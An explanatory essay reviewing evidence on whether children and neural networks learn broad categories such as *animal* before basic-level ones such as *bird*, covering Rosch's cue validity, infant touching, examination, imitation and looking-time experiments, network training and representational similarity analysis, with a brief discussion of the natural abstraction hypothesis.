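# Superordinate before basic-level categories in neural networks and developing children

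## Levels of category and the question of which comes first

A robin is a bird, and a bird is an animal. These categories belong to a taxonomy, a system in which each narrower category falls entirely within a broader one. Psychologists distinguish three levels in such a system. The basic level is the middle one, which people usually use to name things, and it includes *bird* and *tree*. Superordinate categories, such as *animal* and *plant*, each contain several basic-level categories. *Animal*, for example, contains *bird*, *fish* and *dog*. Subordinate categories, such as *robin* and *oak*, are narrower classes within a basic-level category.

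Children learn these categories in their first years. Artificial neural networks, computer programs that learn from examples, pick up many of the same distinctions during training. In both cases, researchers have asked which level comes first. Infants often separate animals from furniture before they separate dogs from cats, and networks often separate broad classes before narrow ones. This order of learning is called coarse-to-fine. In an older view in psychology, children start with middle-level categories such as *bird* and *dog*, then learn broader and narrower ones.

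*How basic-level objects facilitate question-asking in a categorization task* (Ruggeri and Feufel, 2015) defines the levels as nested sets but adds that a category's level depends on a person's expertise and cultural background. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) found that experts, within their own field, used subordinate names as often as basic-level names and categorised just as quickly at the subordinate level as at the basic level. A serious birdwatcher, for example, may say *robin* where other people would say *bird*.

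### The case for the basic level

The classic argument that the middle level is primary comes from *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976), which reports twelve experiments. The argument starts from the observation that the attributes of real things come in bundles. For example, creatures with feathers are more likely to have wings than creatures with fur are. A useful category picks out such a bundle, so someone who knows a thing is a bird can predict a good deal about it.

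Rosch and colleagues made this precise with cue validity. The cue validity of an attribute for a category is the probability that a thing belongs to the category given that it has the attribute, such as P(bird | feathers). The cue validity of a whole category is the sum of these probabilities over its attributes. As an example, suppose a world has eight equally common kinds of animal, four birds and four fish, and one of the birds is the robin. All eight kinds move and eat, only the four birds have feathers, wings and beaks, and only the robin has a red breast. The plants in this world have none of these attributes.

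| Attribute | *animal* | *bird* | *robin* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| moves | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| eats | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| feathers | not common to all | 1 | 0.25 |
| wings | not common to all | 1 | 0.25 |
| beak | not common to all | 1 | 0.25 |
| red breast | not common to all | not common to all | 1 |
| Sum | 2 | 4 | 2 |

*Animal* scores low because its members have little in common, and *robin* scores low because robins share nearly all their features with other birds. The sum is not a probability; if it were, the broadest category would always score highest, since every robin is also an animal.

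Rosch and colleagues found that real categories have roughly this shape, at least for artefacts. They asked 200 students to list the attributes of named objects, and counted an attribute only if at least six of the 20 students who saw a name listed it. Seven judges then corrected the lists. *Furniture* had no common attributes. Tables, lamps and chairs averaged 7.0, and narrower classes such as kitchen chairs averaged 7.8, so almost all of the gain came between *furniture* and *chair*.

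Rosch and colleagues concluded that *bird* and *tree* were basic-level categories for the city-dwelling students they tested, which is why *robin* and *oak* count as subordinate here. They had started by treating *bird* and *tree* as superordinate, because anthropologists had reported that the natural groupings in folk biology lie at the level of *oak* and *maple*. But *bird* had 14 common attributes, compared with an average of 16 for cardinals, eagles and sparrows. The students never listed attributes for *animal* or *plant*, so this experiment does not show the drop in common attributes above *bird* that the theory predicts.

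The experiments on shape included animals. The researchers traced outlines of pictured objects, equalised their size and orientation, and measured how much pairs of outlines overlapped. In 15 of 16 comparisons, outlines from one basic-level category overlapped more than outlines from different categories under the same superordinate. The researchers then drew the average of two outlines and asked students what it was. When both outlines came from one basic-level category, students named it correctly for 25 of 32 drawings. When the outlines came from different basic-level categories under one superordinate, such as a cat and a fish, students picked the right superordinate for only 11 of 32, and did no better than chance on drawings in which they could recognise neither object. An average shape therefore seems to be recognisable for a basic-level category such as chairs, but not for a superordinate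 such as furniture.

Adults also preferred the basic-level name for a picture almost without exception, although they knew the broader and narrower names.

The sorting experiments matter most for the question of development. Children saw three pictures and had to put together the two that were "the same kind of thing". The matching pair might be two cats in a basic-level set, or a cat and a dog in a superordinate set, with a vehicle as the odd one out. Three-year-olds were right 99 percent of the time on the basic-level sets and 55 percent on the superordinate sets, where guessing would give about 33 percent. Four-year-olds were right 96 percent of the time on the superordinate sets.

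Rosch and colleagues took this as a first demonstration that basic-level categories come first in development, but the design supports a weaker conclusion. The odd picture always came from the other superordinate category, so no child had to tell a cat from a dog, and a child who knew only that animals differ from vehicles could have solved every basic-level set. The experiment shows that young children find it easy to match things that look alike and hard to match things that do not. By the age of three they had already had plenty of time to learn both *cat* and *animal*, so the results don't establish which they learned first.

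The opposing claim is that knowledge starts broad and is divided into narrower categories later. Keil (1979), in *Semantic and Conceptual Development*, argued that ontological categories, the most general kinds of thing a child takes to exist, develop in a highly predictable progression. Mandler and McDonough (2000), in *Advancing Downward to the Basic Level*, concluded from experiments with infants that the earliest concepts are about as broad as *animal*, *vehicle* and *furniture*, and that narrower ones come later.

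Infant researchers call such an early grouping a global category, because an infant may treat animals alike without knowing that the group contains birds and dogs. The claim that these groupings come before basic-level ones is called global-before-basic. Mandler and McDonough also complain that nobody has defined the basic level unambiguously, and that psychologists mostly explain it by example. Cue validity is a partial answer, but its value depends on which attributes one counts.

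### How a neural network acquires a distinction

If global categories come before basic ones, a child must learn about animals in general before learning about any particular kind, and it is hard to see how. Neural networks offer one possible mechanism. In *A Parallel Distributed Processing approach to semantic cognition*, Rogers and McClelland describe infants as first distinguishing only broad categories and later making subtler distinctions, and they use networks to explain this progression.

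A network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each unit has a numerical activity level, and each connection has a numerical weight that sets how strongly one unit's activity raises or lowers the next unit's. In a small example network, the input units stand for *robin*, *canary*, *oak* and *pine*, and the output units stand for attributes such as *grows*, *moves*, *flies* and *has roots*. A hidden layer of units with no assigned meaning sits between them. To get the network's output for robins, a researcher switches on the *robin* unit. Activity passes through the weights to the hidden layer and then to the outputs, where high activity in the *flies* unit means the network's answer is that robins fly.

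The weights start as small random numbers, so at first the network gives similar, intermediate outputs for every item. Training then takes one example at a time. The researcher supplies the correct outputs for *robin* (1 for *moves*, 0 for *has roots* and so on), and a program computes the prediction error, commonly the sum of the squared differences between the correct and actual outputs. If the network gives 0.5 for *moves*, that unit adds (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 to the error. The program then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, and shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Each weight *w* changes by −ε × ∂E/∂w, where E is the error and ε is a small constant that keeps the steps short. After many passes through the examples, the errors are small.

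This procedure stores no rules such as "birds fly". *Précis of Semantic Cognition* (Rogers and McClelland, 2008) also describes how people acquire knowledge about meaning as a gradual adjustment of weights in response to experience. Networks that classify photographs or predict the next word of a text have far more weights and different outputs, but they too learn by small corrections that reduce an error.

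One test of whether a network has acquired the distinction between animals and plants is whether it reliably answers that robins and canaries move and that oaks and pines do not. Another test uses the hidden layer, where the pattern of activity that *robin* produces is the network's representation of a robin. Even an untrained network gives *robin* and *oak* slightly different patterns by accident, so researchers need to compare the distances between patterns within and across groups. The network separates animals from plants if the robin's pattern is much closer to the canary's than to the oak's or the pine's, and the other three items are grouped in the same way. If *robin* and *canary* still have nearly the same pattern, the network does not yet separate the two birds.

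Researchers save copies of a network during training (checkpoints) and apply such tests to each one. "The network learned *animal* before *bird*" means that a measure of the broad distinction passed a threshold at an earlier checkpoint than the same measure of the narrower one. The measure changes continuously, researchers choose the threshold, and the output and hidden-layer tests can place the learning at different checkpoints. Progressive differentiation is the pattern in which broad groups of representations form first and then split into narrower ones.

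Researchers who study children face a similar choice about what to measure. Three-month-old infants can tell dogs from cats by sight, but Mandler and McDonough argue that infants don't draw any conceptual conclusions from the difference until some months later.

### Learned first, used first, shared

Arguments about which level "comes first" often run together three questions that need different evidence.

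One question is whether a child or a network learns to distinguish animals from plants before learning to distinguish birds from fish. Answering it requires observations at several ages or training checkpoints.

Another question is which category a mature system can use first. An adult who sees a robin learned all three categories long ago, but one may become available sooner than the others. The order depends on the task. In one of the 1976 experiments, students heard a name and then judged whether a picture matched it. They took 535 milliseconds with basic-level names, their fastest, and 591 with superordinate ones. Macé, Joubert and colleagues (2009), in *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations*, flashed photographs for 26 milliseconds and asked people to lift a finger if they saw a target. People took 40 to 65 milliseconds longer to pick out birds or dogs than to pick out animals, when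 the pictures they had to ignore included other animals. Neither result shows which category was learned first. An adult might reach *bird* first because the word is well practised, even after learning to tell animals from other things years earlier.

The remaining question is which categories different systems share. Any link between this and the order in which they learn categories needs evidence. Two networks might both learn *animal*, *bird* and *robin*, but in opposite orders. Or both might learn broad groups first but differ in what those groups contain, for example if one puts bats with the birds.

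### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The most ambitious claim about shared categories is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) divides the hypothesis into three parts.

1. Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself.
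2. Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
3. Convergence: a wide variety of other learning systems come to use approximately the same summaries.

Wentworth's usual example of a system that can be summarized is a gas in a box. The exact positions and speeds of its particles soon stop mattering to anything outside the box, but the total energy, the number of particles and the volume still matter. If X is the full state of a system, f(X) is the summary and Y is something far away, the claim is that P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)), so once one knows the summary, the remaining detail doesn't improve the prediction of Y.

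A tree, discussed beneath *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, is a less neat example. If a single tree were all that survived of the earth, much of its DNA sequence would not help predict anything elsewhere. But many trees have similar DNA, so what they share helps predict things in many places, which makes *tree* a candidate for a natural abstraction.

The same discussion narrows the claim in two ways. Convergence concerns the structures that systems use internally, so giving the same answers is not enough. The hypothesis also allows some minds to lack a concept, as islanders near the equator may lack the concept of snow, but requires the minds that have it to have recognisably the same one. If the hypothesis holds for the things people care about, it would be much easier to specify to an AI system what people want.

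Rosch and colleagues had made a related proposal 45 years earlier. They held that categories mirror real correlations among attributes, which people can ignore or exaggerate but cannot create, but that the correlations available depend on the perceiver. A dog, for example, can detect structure in smells that no human can. Similarly, a network trained only on photographs, or only on text, has access to different correlations than people do.

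The hypothesis does not predict the order in which a system learns its abstractions, but that order might still be evidence for it. A system that learns by reducing prediction error should tend to learn early the regularities that reduce error most across its examples. If the division between animals and plants is such a regularity in the world, rather than a habit of human minds, then children and networks should both learn it early. Early learning would then help identify the categories that different systems are likely to share.

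Research on the basic level complicates this reasoning. Measured by cue validity, *bird* captures the structure of the world better than *animal* does. If learners nevertheless begin with *animal*, the order in which they acquire categories follows some other property of their experience. It is not yet known what that property is or whether it is related to how widely a category is shared.

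## Infants' behaviour: touching, examining, imitating and looking

Infants cannot name toys or sort them on request, so psychologists infer their categories from what they do. In some experiments, infants handle small, realistic toys, and researchers record which ones they touch, examine or use. In others, researchers time how long infants look at each picture they are shown. The results seem to conflict. Infants tested with toys usually separate animals from vehicles months before they separate dogs from cats, but infants tested with pictures can separate dogs from cats at three months.

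### Touching toys in sequence

Mandler and Bauer (1988) studied children in their second year with a procedure called sequential touching. The experimenter sets out toys from two categories without naming them and lets the child play. A child who touches one animal after another more often than would happen by chance is treating the animals as alike.

*Biological Motion Primes the Animate/Inanimate Distinction in Infancy* (Poulin-Dubois, Crivello and Wright, 2015) used a typical version of the task, in which infants had two minutes with a tray holding four toys from each of two categories. The researchers measured each infant's average run length, where a run is an unbroken series of touches to toys of one category. A child who has just touched one toy and picks at random among the other seven has a 3 in 7 chance of staying in the same category, so the average run length expected by chance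 is 1/(1 − 3/7) = 1.75 touches.

In Mandler and Bauer's experiments, 16-month-olds separated dogs from cars but not cars from trucks. A child who knows only that animals differ from vehicles can separate dogs from cars, and Rosch and colleagues' three-year-olds could have solved their basic-level sets the same way. At 18 months, children separated a varied set of animals from a varied set of vehicles, but not dogs from horses. Mandler (2000), in *Perceptual and Conceptual Processes in Infancy*, reports that even two-year-olds did not separate dogs from rabbits, tables from chairs or spoons from forks. They did separate dogs from birds and from fish, so children may go through a stage between *animal* and *dog* in which they divide animals by habitat.

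Bornstein and Arterberry (2010) ran the procedure at four levels of inclusiveness with children from 12 to 30 months old. The broadest level grouped ducks, lions, pigs and porpoises together as animals. Children reliably grouped such animals by 18 months, but only about half of the infants did so at 12 months, when the average run length showed only a trend. Poulin-Dubois and colleagues cite the study as evidence that infants form broader categories before narrower ones.

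The weak result at 12 months may reflect the task more than the infants' knowledge. Poulin-Dubois and colleagues showed 79 infants of that age one of three videos before the toys. One video showed eleven moving dots at the joints of a walking person. The 25 infants who saw it then touched animals and vehicles in runs averaging 2.02, against 1.57 for the 26 who saw dots moving at random. The walking dots did not help with furniture and vehicles, where the average was 1.63. The statistical evidence that 2.02 exceeds chance is modest. But the video lasted at most three and a half minutes, so it more likely prompted infants to use a distinction they already had than taught them what animals are.

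### Examining one toy at a time

Mandler and McDonough (1993) tested infants aged 7 to 11 months with a simpler procedure, object examination. The researchers give the infant several toys from one category, such as animals, one after another, followed by a new animal and then a toy from another category, such as a truck. They time how long the infant examines each toy, leaving out mouthing, banging and idle looking. If the infant examines the truck for longer than the new animal, they conclude that the infant had grouped the animals together.

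Infants in this age range separated animals from vehicles. From 9 months they also separated toy birds from toy aeroplanes, although all the toys had outstretched wings and similar shapes. In further experiments published in 1998, Mandler and McDonough found that infants separated furniture from both animals and vehicles by 9 months. Infants also separated plants from animals and vehicles at 11 months, the only age tested with plants.

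Infants were slower to make narrower distinctions among animals. They separated dogs from birds, but not from rabbits or fish. *Drinking and driving don't mix* (Mandler and McDonough, 1996) reports the success with dogs and birds in infants as young as 7 months. Infants showed no sign of distinguishing dogs from cats at 7 months, began to do so at 9 months and clearly did so at 11 months, although these were probably the animals they knew best. Infants of 7 to 11 months never separated tables, chairs and beds.

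Vehicles were an exception, as infants separated cars from motorcycles and from aeroplanes in the same age range in which they failed to separate dogs from rabbits. Mandler suggests that infants in southern California, where the experiments took place, see many kinds of vehicles from their car seats. If so, the age at which a basic-level category appears depends on experience, and some basic-level categories may appear about as early as the global category.

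Most of these comparisons used different infants at different ages. In *The global-to-basic level shift in infants' categorical thinking*, Pauen (2002) tested the same 20 infants at 8 and 12 months. All took a basic-level test, with either dogs and birds or chairs and tables, and half first took a global test with animals and furniture. At 8 months the infants passed the global test and failed the basic-level one. At 12 months they passed the basic-level test, but in the global test they treated a new member of the familiar category and a member of the other category as equally new.

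The 12-month-olds had surely not forgotten how animals differ from furniture. Perhaps they had begun to notice differences among animals, and so found a new animal as interesting as a chair. Whatever the reason, the result shows a change in which distinction guides infants' attention, but it is weaker evidence about when they acquire each distinction. Only ten infants took the global test.

Small changes in procedure can also reverse the order. Waxman and Markow (1995) let 12-month-olds examine half as many toys before the test as Mandler and McDonough had. These infants separated cows from dinosaurs but not animals from vehicles. Mandler argues that infants can see from a few examples that cows look alike, but need more to see that a very mixed set of toys are all animals.

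### Copying an action

A third procedure, generalized imitation, tests which facts infants attach to a category. The experimenter demonstrates an action with one toy, such as giving a toy dog a drink from a cup. The experimenter then removes the dog and gives the infant the cup and two other toys, such as a cat and a truck. Infants tend to copy what they have seen, so their choice of toy shows how broadly they think the action applies.

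Mandler and McDonough tested 32 infants aged 14 months with two actions that suit animals (drinking and sleeping in a bed) and two that suit vehicles (starting with a key and giving a ride). After seeing an action demonstrated, infants performed it first with a toy from the right domain in 67 percent of tests and with the other toy in 11 percent. Before any demonstration, the figures were 30 percent and 10 percent, so the infants had not learned the difference from the experiment.

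Half of the infants were given new toys that resembled the demonstration toy, such as a cat after a dog, and the other half were given dissimilar ones, such as a fish after a dog. Infants performed 55 percent of the actions with similar toys and 42 percent with dissimilar ones. The difference was not statistically significant, and Mandler and McDonough attributed it mainly to a doll that would not sit properly on the aeroplane. However, each group contained only 16 infants, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of similarity.

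The researchers then tested 16 more infants with toys they had almost certainly never seen in action, including an armadillo, an anteater and a forklift truck. The scores were 72 percent and 13 percent. In a final experiment with 16 infants, the experimenter demonstrated each action on both a right and a wrong toy, for example by giving a drink to a rabbit and a motorcycle. Infants still chose the right toy first in 57 percent of tests and the wrong one in 22 percent, though they often went on to use the wrong one as well.

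Mandler and McDonough later tested whether infants simply regard each demonstration as a game for one sort of toy. They used actions that suit both animals and vehicles, such as going into a building. Fourteen-month-olds copied that action with either kind of toy, but still reserved drinking for animals and keys for vehicles.

These experiments leave the basic level largely untested, because both dogs and cats drink, and even an adult who knew all about them might give either one a drink. Actions that suit a narrower category are more informative, such as washing dishes in a sink rather than a bathtub, or putting a bird rather than a rabbit in a nest. Mandler and McDonough tested such actions in 2000 with eight children at each age. The table gives the average number of actions that children performed first with the right object and with the wrong one.

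| Age | Household objects, out of 4: right / wrong | Vehicles, out of 2: right / wrong | Animals, out of 2: right / wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 months | 1.25 / 1.63 | 0.63 / 0.13 | 1.00 / 0.25 |
| 19 months | 2.75 / 1.00 | 1.63 / 0.25 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| 24 months | 3.00 / 1.00 | 1.75 / 0.13 | 1.63 / 0.13 |

In tests with household objects, 14-month-olds brushed a puppet's hair with a toothbrush about as readily as with a hairbrush, but by 19 months most children limited the action to the right object. The younger children mostly chose correctly when the wrong object came from a more distant category, such as a bed instead of a bathtub. In that test, another eight 14-month-olds averaged 2.63 right choices and 0.50 wrong ones.

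The results for animals are much less orderly. Mandler and McDonough conclude that 14-month-olds do not distinguish basic-level categories of animal, but these children chose the right animal more often than the wrong one, while the 19-month-olds chose each equally often. With eight children per group and only two actions, the younger children could have done better by chance. Imitation therefore provides good evidence that knowledge of household objects starts broad and then narrows, but only weak evidence that knowledge of animals does.

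### Looking at pictures

Three-month-old infants cannot pick up a toy cup, but they look longer at things that are new to them. Alessandroni and Rodríguez (2020), in *The development of categorisation and conceptual thinking in early childhood*, describe how researchers use this preference. In a familiarization phase, the infant sees pictures from one category, such as cats. In the test, the infant sees a new cat and a dog together. The novelty score is the time spent looking at the dog divided by the total looking time, so six seconds on the dog and four on the cat give 60 percent. If a group's scores are reliably above 50 percent, the researchers conclude that the infants had formed a category of cats that includes the new cat and excludes dogs. Researchers test other infants as controls to check that infants can tell the cats apart and don't simply prefer looking at dogs.

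Quinn, Eimas and Rosenkrantz (1993) found with this method that infants of three to four months distinguish dogs from cats. The learning was asymmetrical, partly because dogs' faces vary more than cats' faces. Eimas and Quinn (1994) found that infants who had seen as few as 12 pictures of horses excluded zebras and giraffes from the category. After seeing cats, infants excluded tigers at three months, and lionesses as well at six months.

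Behl-Chadha (1996) showed that three-month-olds could form a category of tables that excluded chairs and couches, and a category of four-legged mammals that excluded birds and cars. But the mammal category did not clearly exclude fish or furniture, and the infants did not separate furniture from vehicles. Mandler takes these results as a sign that categories based on appearance are harder to form at the superordinate level. She adds that nobody had tested whether three-month-olds could form a category of all animals, including birds and fish.

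Some looking experiments, however, favour the superordinate level. Quinn and Johnson, who also simulated this kind of learning in neural networks, found that two-month-olds formed a broad category from pictures but not a narrow one. Infants who had seen various mammals treated furniture as new, but those who had seen cats did not treat a rabbit, an elephant or a dog as new.

Younger and Fearing (2000), in *A Global-to-Basic Trend in Early Categorization*, found a similar order in older infants. They familiarized infants of 4 to 10 months with members of two basic-level categories instead of one. After seeing cats and horses mixed together, an infant who has formed a separate category for each will find a dog new, while one who has formed a single broad category will find it familiar. Ten-month-olds formed separate categories for every pair tested. Seven-month-olds did so only when the two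 categories came from different global domains, and otherwise formed a single broad one.

Seven-month-olds can therefore lump together categories as narrow as those that three-month-olds tell apart. When a three-month-old sees only cats, the experimenter has already grouped them. An infant who sees a mixture of categories must work out the groups alone, as infants usually have to at home.

### Categories learned during the test

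One way to reconcile the experiments is to ask when the infants formed the category. Three-month-olds in a looking experiment need not have known anything about horses beforehand. They could have learned what the horses in a dozen pictures looked like and compared the zebra with those. Their success shows that they can learn a narrow category quickly from examples, but not that they had one before the experiment.

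Object examination has the same weakness, since the infant handles a series of toy animals before the test. Waxman and Markow's result suggests that the number of toys in the series matters. Sequential touching has no familiarization phase. Imitation gives the most direct evidence of knowledge infants had before the experiment, because they chose suitable toys for the actions before anyone had demonstrated the actions.

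This explanation accounts for the early successes with pictures better than for the later failures with toys. If 3-month-olds can learn to separate dogs from cats within minutes, it is not obvious why 7-month-olds who handle a series of toy dogs do not then treat a toy cat as new.

### What things look like and what they are

Mandler proposes that infants form two kinds of category by different processes. Perceptual categories summarise what things look like. They form automatically, and people cannot say what they are based on. Adults, for example, can tell men's faces from women's without knowing how. Conceptual categories concern what kind of thing something is, and infants build them by attending closely to what things do. An infant might notice that some things start moving by themselves and respond to other things from a distance. Dogs, birds and fish all do this, so the infant's first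 concept of an animal covers all of them and gives the infant no reason to treat dogs and cats differently.

On this account, three-month-olds who look longer at a dog are using a perceptual category, while seven-month-olds who examine a toy cat no longer than a toy dog are treating them as the same kind of thing, even though they can see the difference. Mandler argues that the examination task is not simply less sensitive than the looking task, because nine-month-olds separate furniture from vehicles when examining objects, but Behl-Chadha's three-month-olds did not separate furniture from vehicles when looking at pictures.

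But several things vary at once in these comparisons. The infants differ in age, the photographs contain finer detail than the toys, and handling an object is more absorbing than looking at a picture. Mandler acknowledges these differences and says the reasons for the different results are not yet known.

Other psychologists doubt that there are two separate processes. Nelson, in *A welcome turn to meaning in infant development*, one of four 2004 commentaries on Mandler's theory, accepts most of the theory but questions whether imitation always involves meaning and whether perception is always unconscious. In another commentary, Quinn argues that appearance alone can support a broad category. Infants who had seen pictures of people formed a category that also included cats, horses and fish. The common element may be a general animal shape, a head joined to a long body with limbs or fins.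 Quinn sees movement and language as further sources of information for the same process.

Murphy argues that the looking experiments do not show that infants have no thoughts about what things are. Anyone shown only photographs can learn only what the things in them look like, and an adult in the same experiment would also form a category based on appearance. The infants might still be wondering whether the furry things can move.

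Shutts and Spelke point out that infants' looking time sometimes reflects much more than appearance. It can depend on the goal of a person's action, or on something that happened more than a minute earlier. They doubt that any procedure measures only perception or only concepts.

Murphy, like Shutts and Spelke, is more convincing than Mandler on this part of the argument. Mandler has good evidence, especially from the imitation experiments, that infants know something about animals beyond what a particular dog looks like. But the claim that looking reveals one system and handling another rests on comparisons between experiments that differ in too many other ways. The dispute also matters for comparisons with neural networks, because a network that learns from photographs alone can use only appearance.

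### Legs, wheels and faces

A more specific objection is that infants respond to parts. Most animals have legs and most vehicles have wheels, so an infant could separate the two groups without any idea of an animal. In a sequential-touching study by Rakison and Butterworth (1998), children of 14 and 18 months separated toy animals from toy vehicles when the toys had their usual legs and wheels, but not when the experimenters had removed these parts. Rakison (2000) argued more generally that infants' groupings look like a taxonomy only to adults, who know which categories the parts go with.

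Mandler agrees that infants must use visible features to recognise a toy as an animal, but she argues that these features do not determine what infants take the category to mean. Some of the toy aeroplanes had a painted mouth, like the Flying Tiger fighter planes of the Second World War, but infants did not give them a drink. Some of the birds had no facial markings except a beak, and infants still treated them as animals. Infants also gave fish a drink, although fish have no legs. She does not think that differences between rounded and straight outlines could explain the results, because infants also separate furniture from vehicles.

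These examples count against explaining infants' choices by any single feature, but a combination of features could still explain them. In the 1996 imitation experiments, children always chose between an animal and a vehicle. A child who had learned that things with wheels take keys and other things drink would give the fish a drink and pass the test. Shutts and Spelke raise a similar possibility, that infants see the demonstration as a thing with eyes and a varied texture getting a drink.

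Two experiments with other toys are weak evidence against the simplest versions of the objection. Poulin-Dubois and colleagues included a dolphin among their animals and a boat among their vehicles. The dolphin appeared in 23 percent of runs, close to the 25 percent expected for one of four animals, so the infants do not seem to have been looking for legs. In *The Categorization of Objects With Uniform Texture at Superordinate and Living/Non-living Levels*, Taniguchi, Tanabe-Ishibashi and Itakura (2020) 3D-printed every toy in the same translucent resin to remove differences in texture. Infants aged 7 and 10 months still examined a toy from a new superordinate category for longer. Infants at the other ages from 4 to 11 months did not reliably do so, but the study had only about four infants at each age, 32 in total.

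Shutts and Spelke suggest a better test, which keeps an object's appearance the same and varies what the infant has seen it do. Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998) had already used this approach to study gaze following. Twelve-month-olds turned to follow the "gaze" of a faceless object if it had earlier responded to a person, but not if it had moved and beeped without responding. Infants of that age can evidently classify a thing by its behaviour, but this result doesn't show whether they do so when they give a toy armadillo a drink.

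The objection that infants sort by parts is stronger against Mandler's account of what infants know than against the order of learning. Most animals have legs and most vehicles have wheels, so an infant who sorts by these parts will separate most animals from most vehicles, but not dogs from cats. The groupings still go from broad to narrow, though the broad group might be closer to *things with legs* than to *animal*.

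### Easier and harder comparisons

Dogs look more like cats than like trucks, so infants may pass the global tests first only because the items are easier to tell apart, not because of the level of the category. Rosch and colleagues' sorting experiment had the opposite problem, since its basic-level sets contained the easier comparisons.

Several results fit this explanation. Younger and Fearing, who offer a perceptual account of the shift from global to basic-level categories, found that 7-month-olds could distinguish two basic-level categories if these came from different domains. The 14-month-olds who confused a sink with a bathtub did not confuse it with a bed. In unpublished work that Mandler describes, 11-month-olds looking at pictures failed to separate animals from vehicles when the test pictures had similar outlines.

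The best counter-evidence comes from comparisons in which visual similarity and category level predict different results. Birds and aeroplanes with outstretched wings look alike but belong to different domains, and infants separated them from 9 months. Dogs and fish look very different but are both animals, and infants of 7 to 11 months did not separate them. If difficulty depended only on overall shape, the results should have been the reverse.

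But toys can also look similar or different in ways other than overall shape. Birds and aeroplanes may differ in some detail that strikes infants but that adults overlook when they judge the two similar. Mandler and McDonough's 7-month-olds also separated dogs from birds, which have very different outlines, though they failed to separate dogs from fish. To settle the question, researchers would have to measure how different the toys look to infants, and then compare global and basic-level pairs that look equally different.

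A supporter of coarse-to-fine learning could also accept the objection. Members of different broad categories usually differ more than members of the same one, so if infants separate very different things before similar ones, they will usually learn broad distinctions first. This would explain the order without requiring infants to have any special interest in high levels of a taxonomy. It would also predict exceptions wherever a narrow distinction is easy to see or a broad one is hard to see.

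### Inferring an order from ages

Infants who succeed at a task can make the distinction by that age, at least in that setting. Those who fail may lack the distinction, have it but ignore it, or find the task too demanding. For example, 12-month-olds who did not separate animals from vehicles by touch did so after watching dots that moved like a person, and Pauen's 12-month-olds failed with animals and furniture after passing at 8 months. The age at which infants first succeed is therefore only an upper limit on when they acquire a distinction.

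For the same reason, it is risky to infer the order in which infants learn narrow and broad categories by comparing results from different procedures. Infants distinguish dogs from cats at 3 months when looking at pictures, and animals from vehicles at about 7 months when examining objects, but this does not show that they learn about dogs and cats four months earlier. Within a single procedure, infants usually distinguish broad categories before narrow ones, but at very different ages depending on the procedure. In looking experiments, this order appears between 2 and 3 months if infants see one category at a time, and between 7 and 10 months if they see two. In object examination it appears between about 7 and 11 months, and in imitation with household objects between 14 and 19 months.

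This repetition is better evidence that global categories come before basic ones than any one experiment, because the procedures have different weaknesses. It also makes it unlikely that infants move from global to basic categories at one particular age. They may go from broad to narrow each time they have to use what they know in a new way. The exceptions, such as the early separation of cars from motorcycles, show that the order is a tendency that experience and the choice of items can override.

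Even a reliable order would not show how the later category arises. An infant who separates animals from furniture at 8 months and dogs from birds at 12 months may have divided the animal category in two, or may have learned two separate distinctions, one of which took longer. The infant would behave the same way in both cases. Progressive differentiation is a claim about how the infant's representations are arranged, and a choice between two toys reveals very little about that.

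## Infant brain recordings and maps of looking time

To see how an infant's representations are arranged, researchers need to compare many items at once and find which ones produce similar looking times or similar brain activity. They have done this with infants as young as two months. At that age, two pictures of cats evoke more similar activity in part of the visual cortex than pictures of different kinds of things do, and animals in general evoke different activity from everything else. The basic and superordinate levels are both present at two months, which seems to conflict with the order in which infants distinguish them when handling toys.

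### Representational similarity analysis

Most of these studies depend on one method, representational similarity analysis, which Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, divide into three steps.

The first step is to measure the pattern of activity each picture evokes. Suppose an infant sees two cats, a bird and a tree while a scanner records four small blocks of brain tissue, called voxels. The invented figures below give each voxel's activity relative to the average of the four.

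| Picture | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 | Voxel 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cat A | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| cat B | 2 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| bird | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| tree | −2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The second step is to calculate how different each pair of patterns is. A common measure, 1 minus the correlation, runs from 0 for patterns with the same shape to 2 for opposite ones. For these numbers, the correlation is the sum of the voxel-by-voxel products divided by 10. The correlation between the two cats is (4 + 1 + 2 + 2)/10 = 0.9, so their dissimilarity is 0.1.

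In the third step, researchers compare the dissimilarities with those a hypothesis predicts. A model of animacy, the distinction between animate and inanimate things, predicts a dissimilarity of 0 for two animals and 1 for an animal and a tree. A basic-level model predicts 0 only for the two cats.

| Pair | Measured | Animacy model | Basic-level model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cat A and cat B | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
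| cat A and bird | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| cat B and bird | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| bird and tree | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| cat A and tree | 1.3 | 1 | 1 |
| cat B and tree | 1.6 | 1 | 1 |

The measured column has a rank correlation of 0.88 with the animacy model and 0.65 with the basic-level model, so one brain region can fit both. Researchers can also replace the model with another brain, a neural network or a set of looking times. They compare only the lists of dissimilarities, so they do not have to match voxels to network units.

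The two models overlap because both predict that the cats are alike. In this example, a region that distinguished cats, birds and trees equally well, without grouping the animals together, would still correlate at 0.45 with the animacy model. The overlap shrinks with more categories, but it matters for any claim that both levels are present.

### Looking time as a measure of similarity

Spriet, Abassi and colleagues (2022), in *Visual object categorization in infancy*, applied the method to looking times. They showed infants of 4, 10 and 19 months 36 pairs of pictures, each pair for five seconds. The pictures came from eight categories: human faces, human bodies, animal faces, animal bodies, and four classes of inanimate things, divided by whether they were natural or artificial and large or small in real life. The researchers assumed that infants divide their looking more evenly between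 things that seem alike to them, so they measured the dissimilarity of a pair as the difference between the two looking times divided by their sum. If an infant looks at one picture for three seconds and the other for one second, the dissimilarity is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. There was no familiarization phase, so the experimenter did not group the pictures for the infants beforehand.

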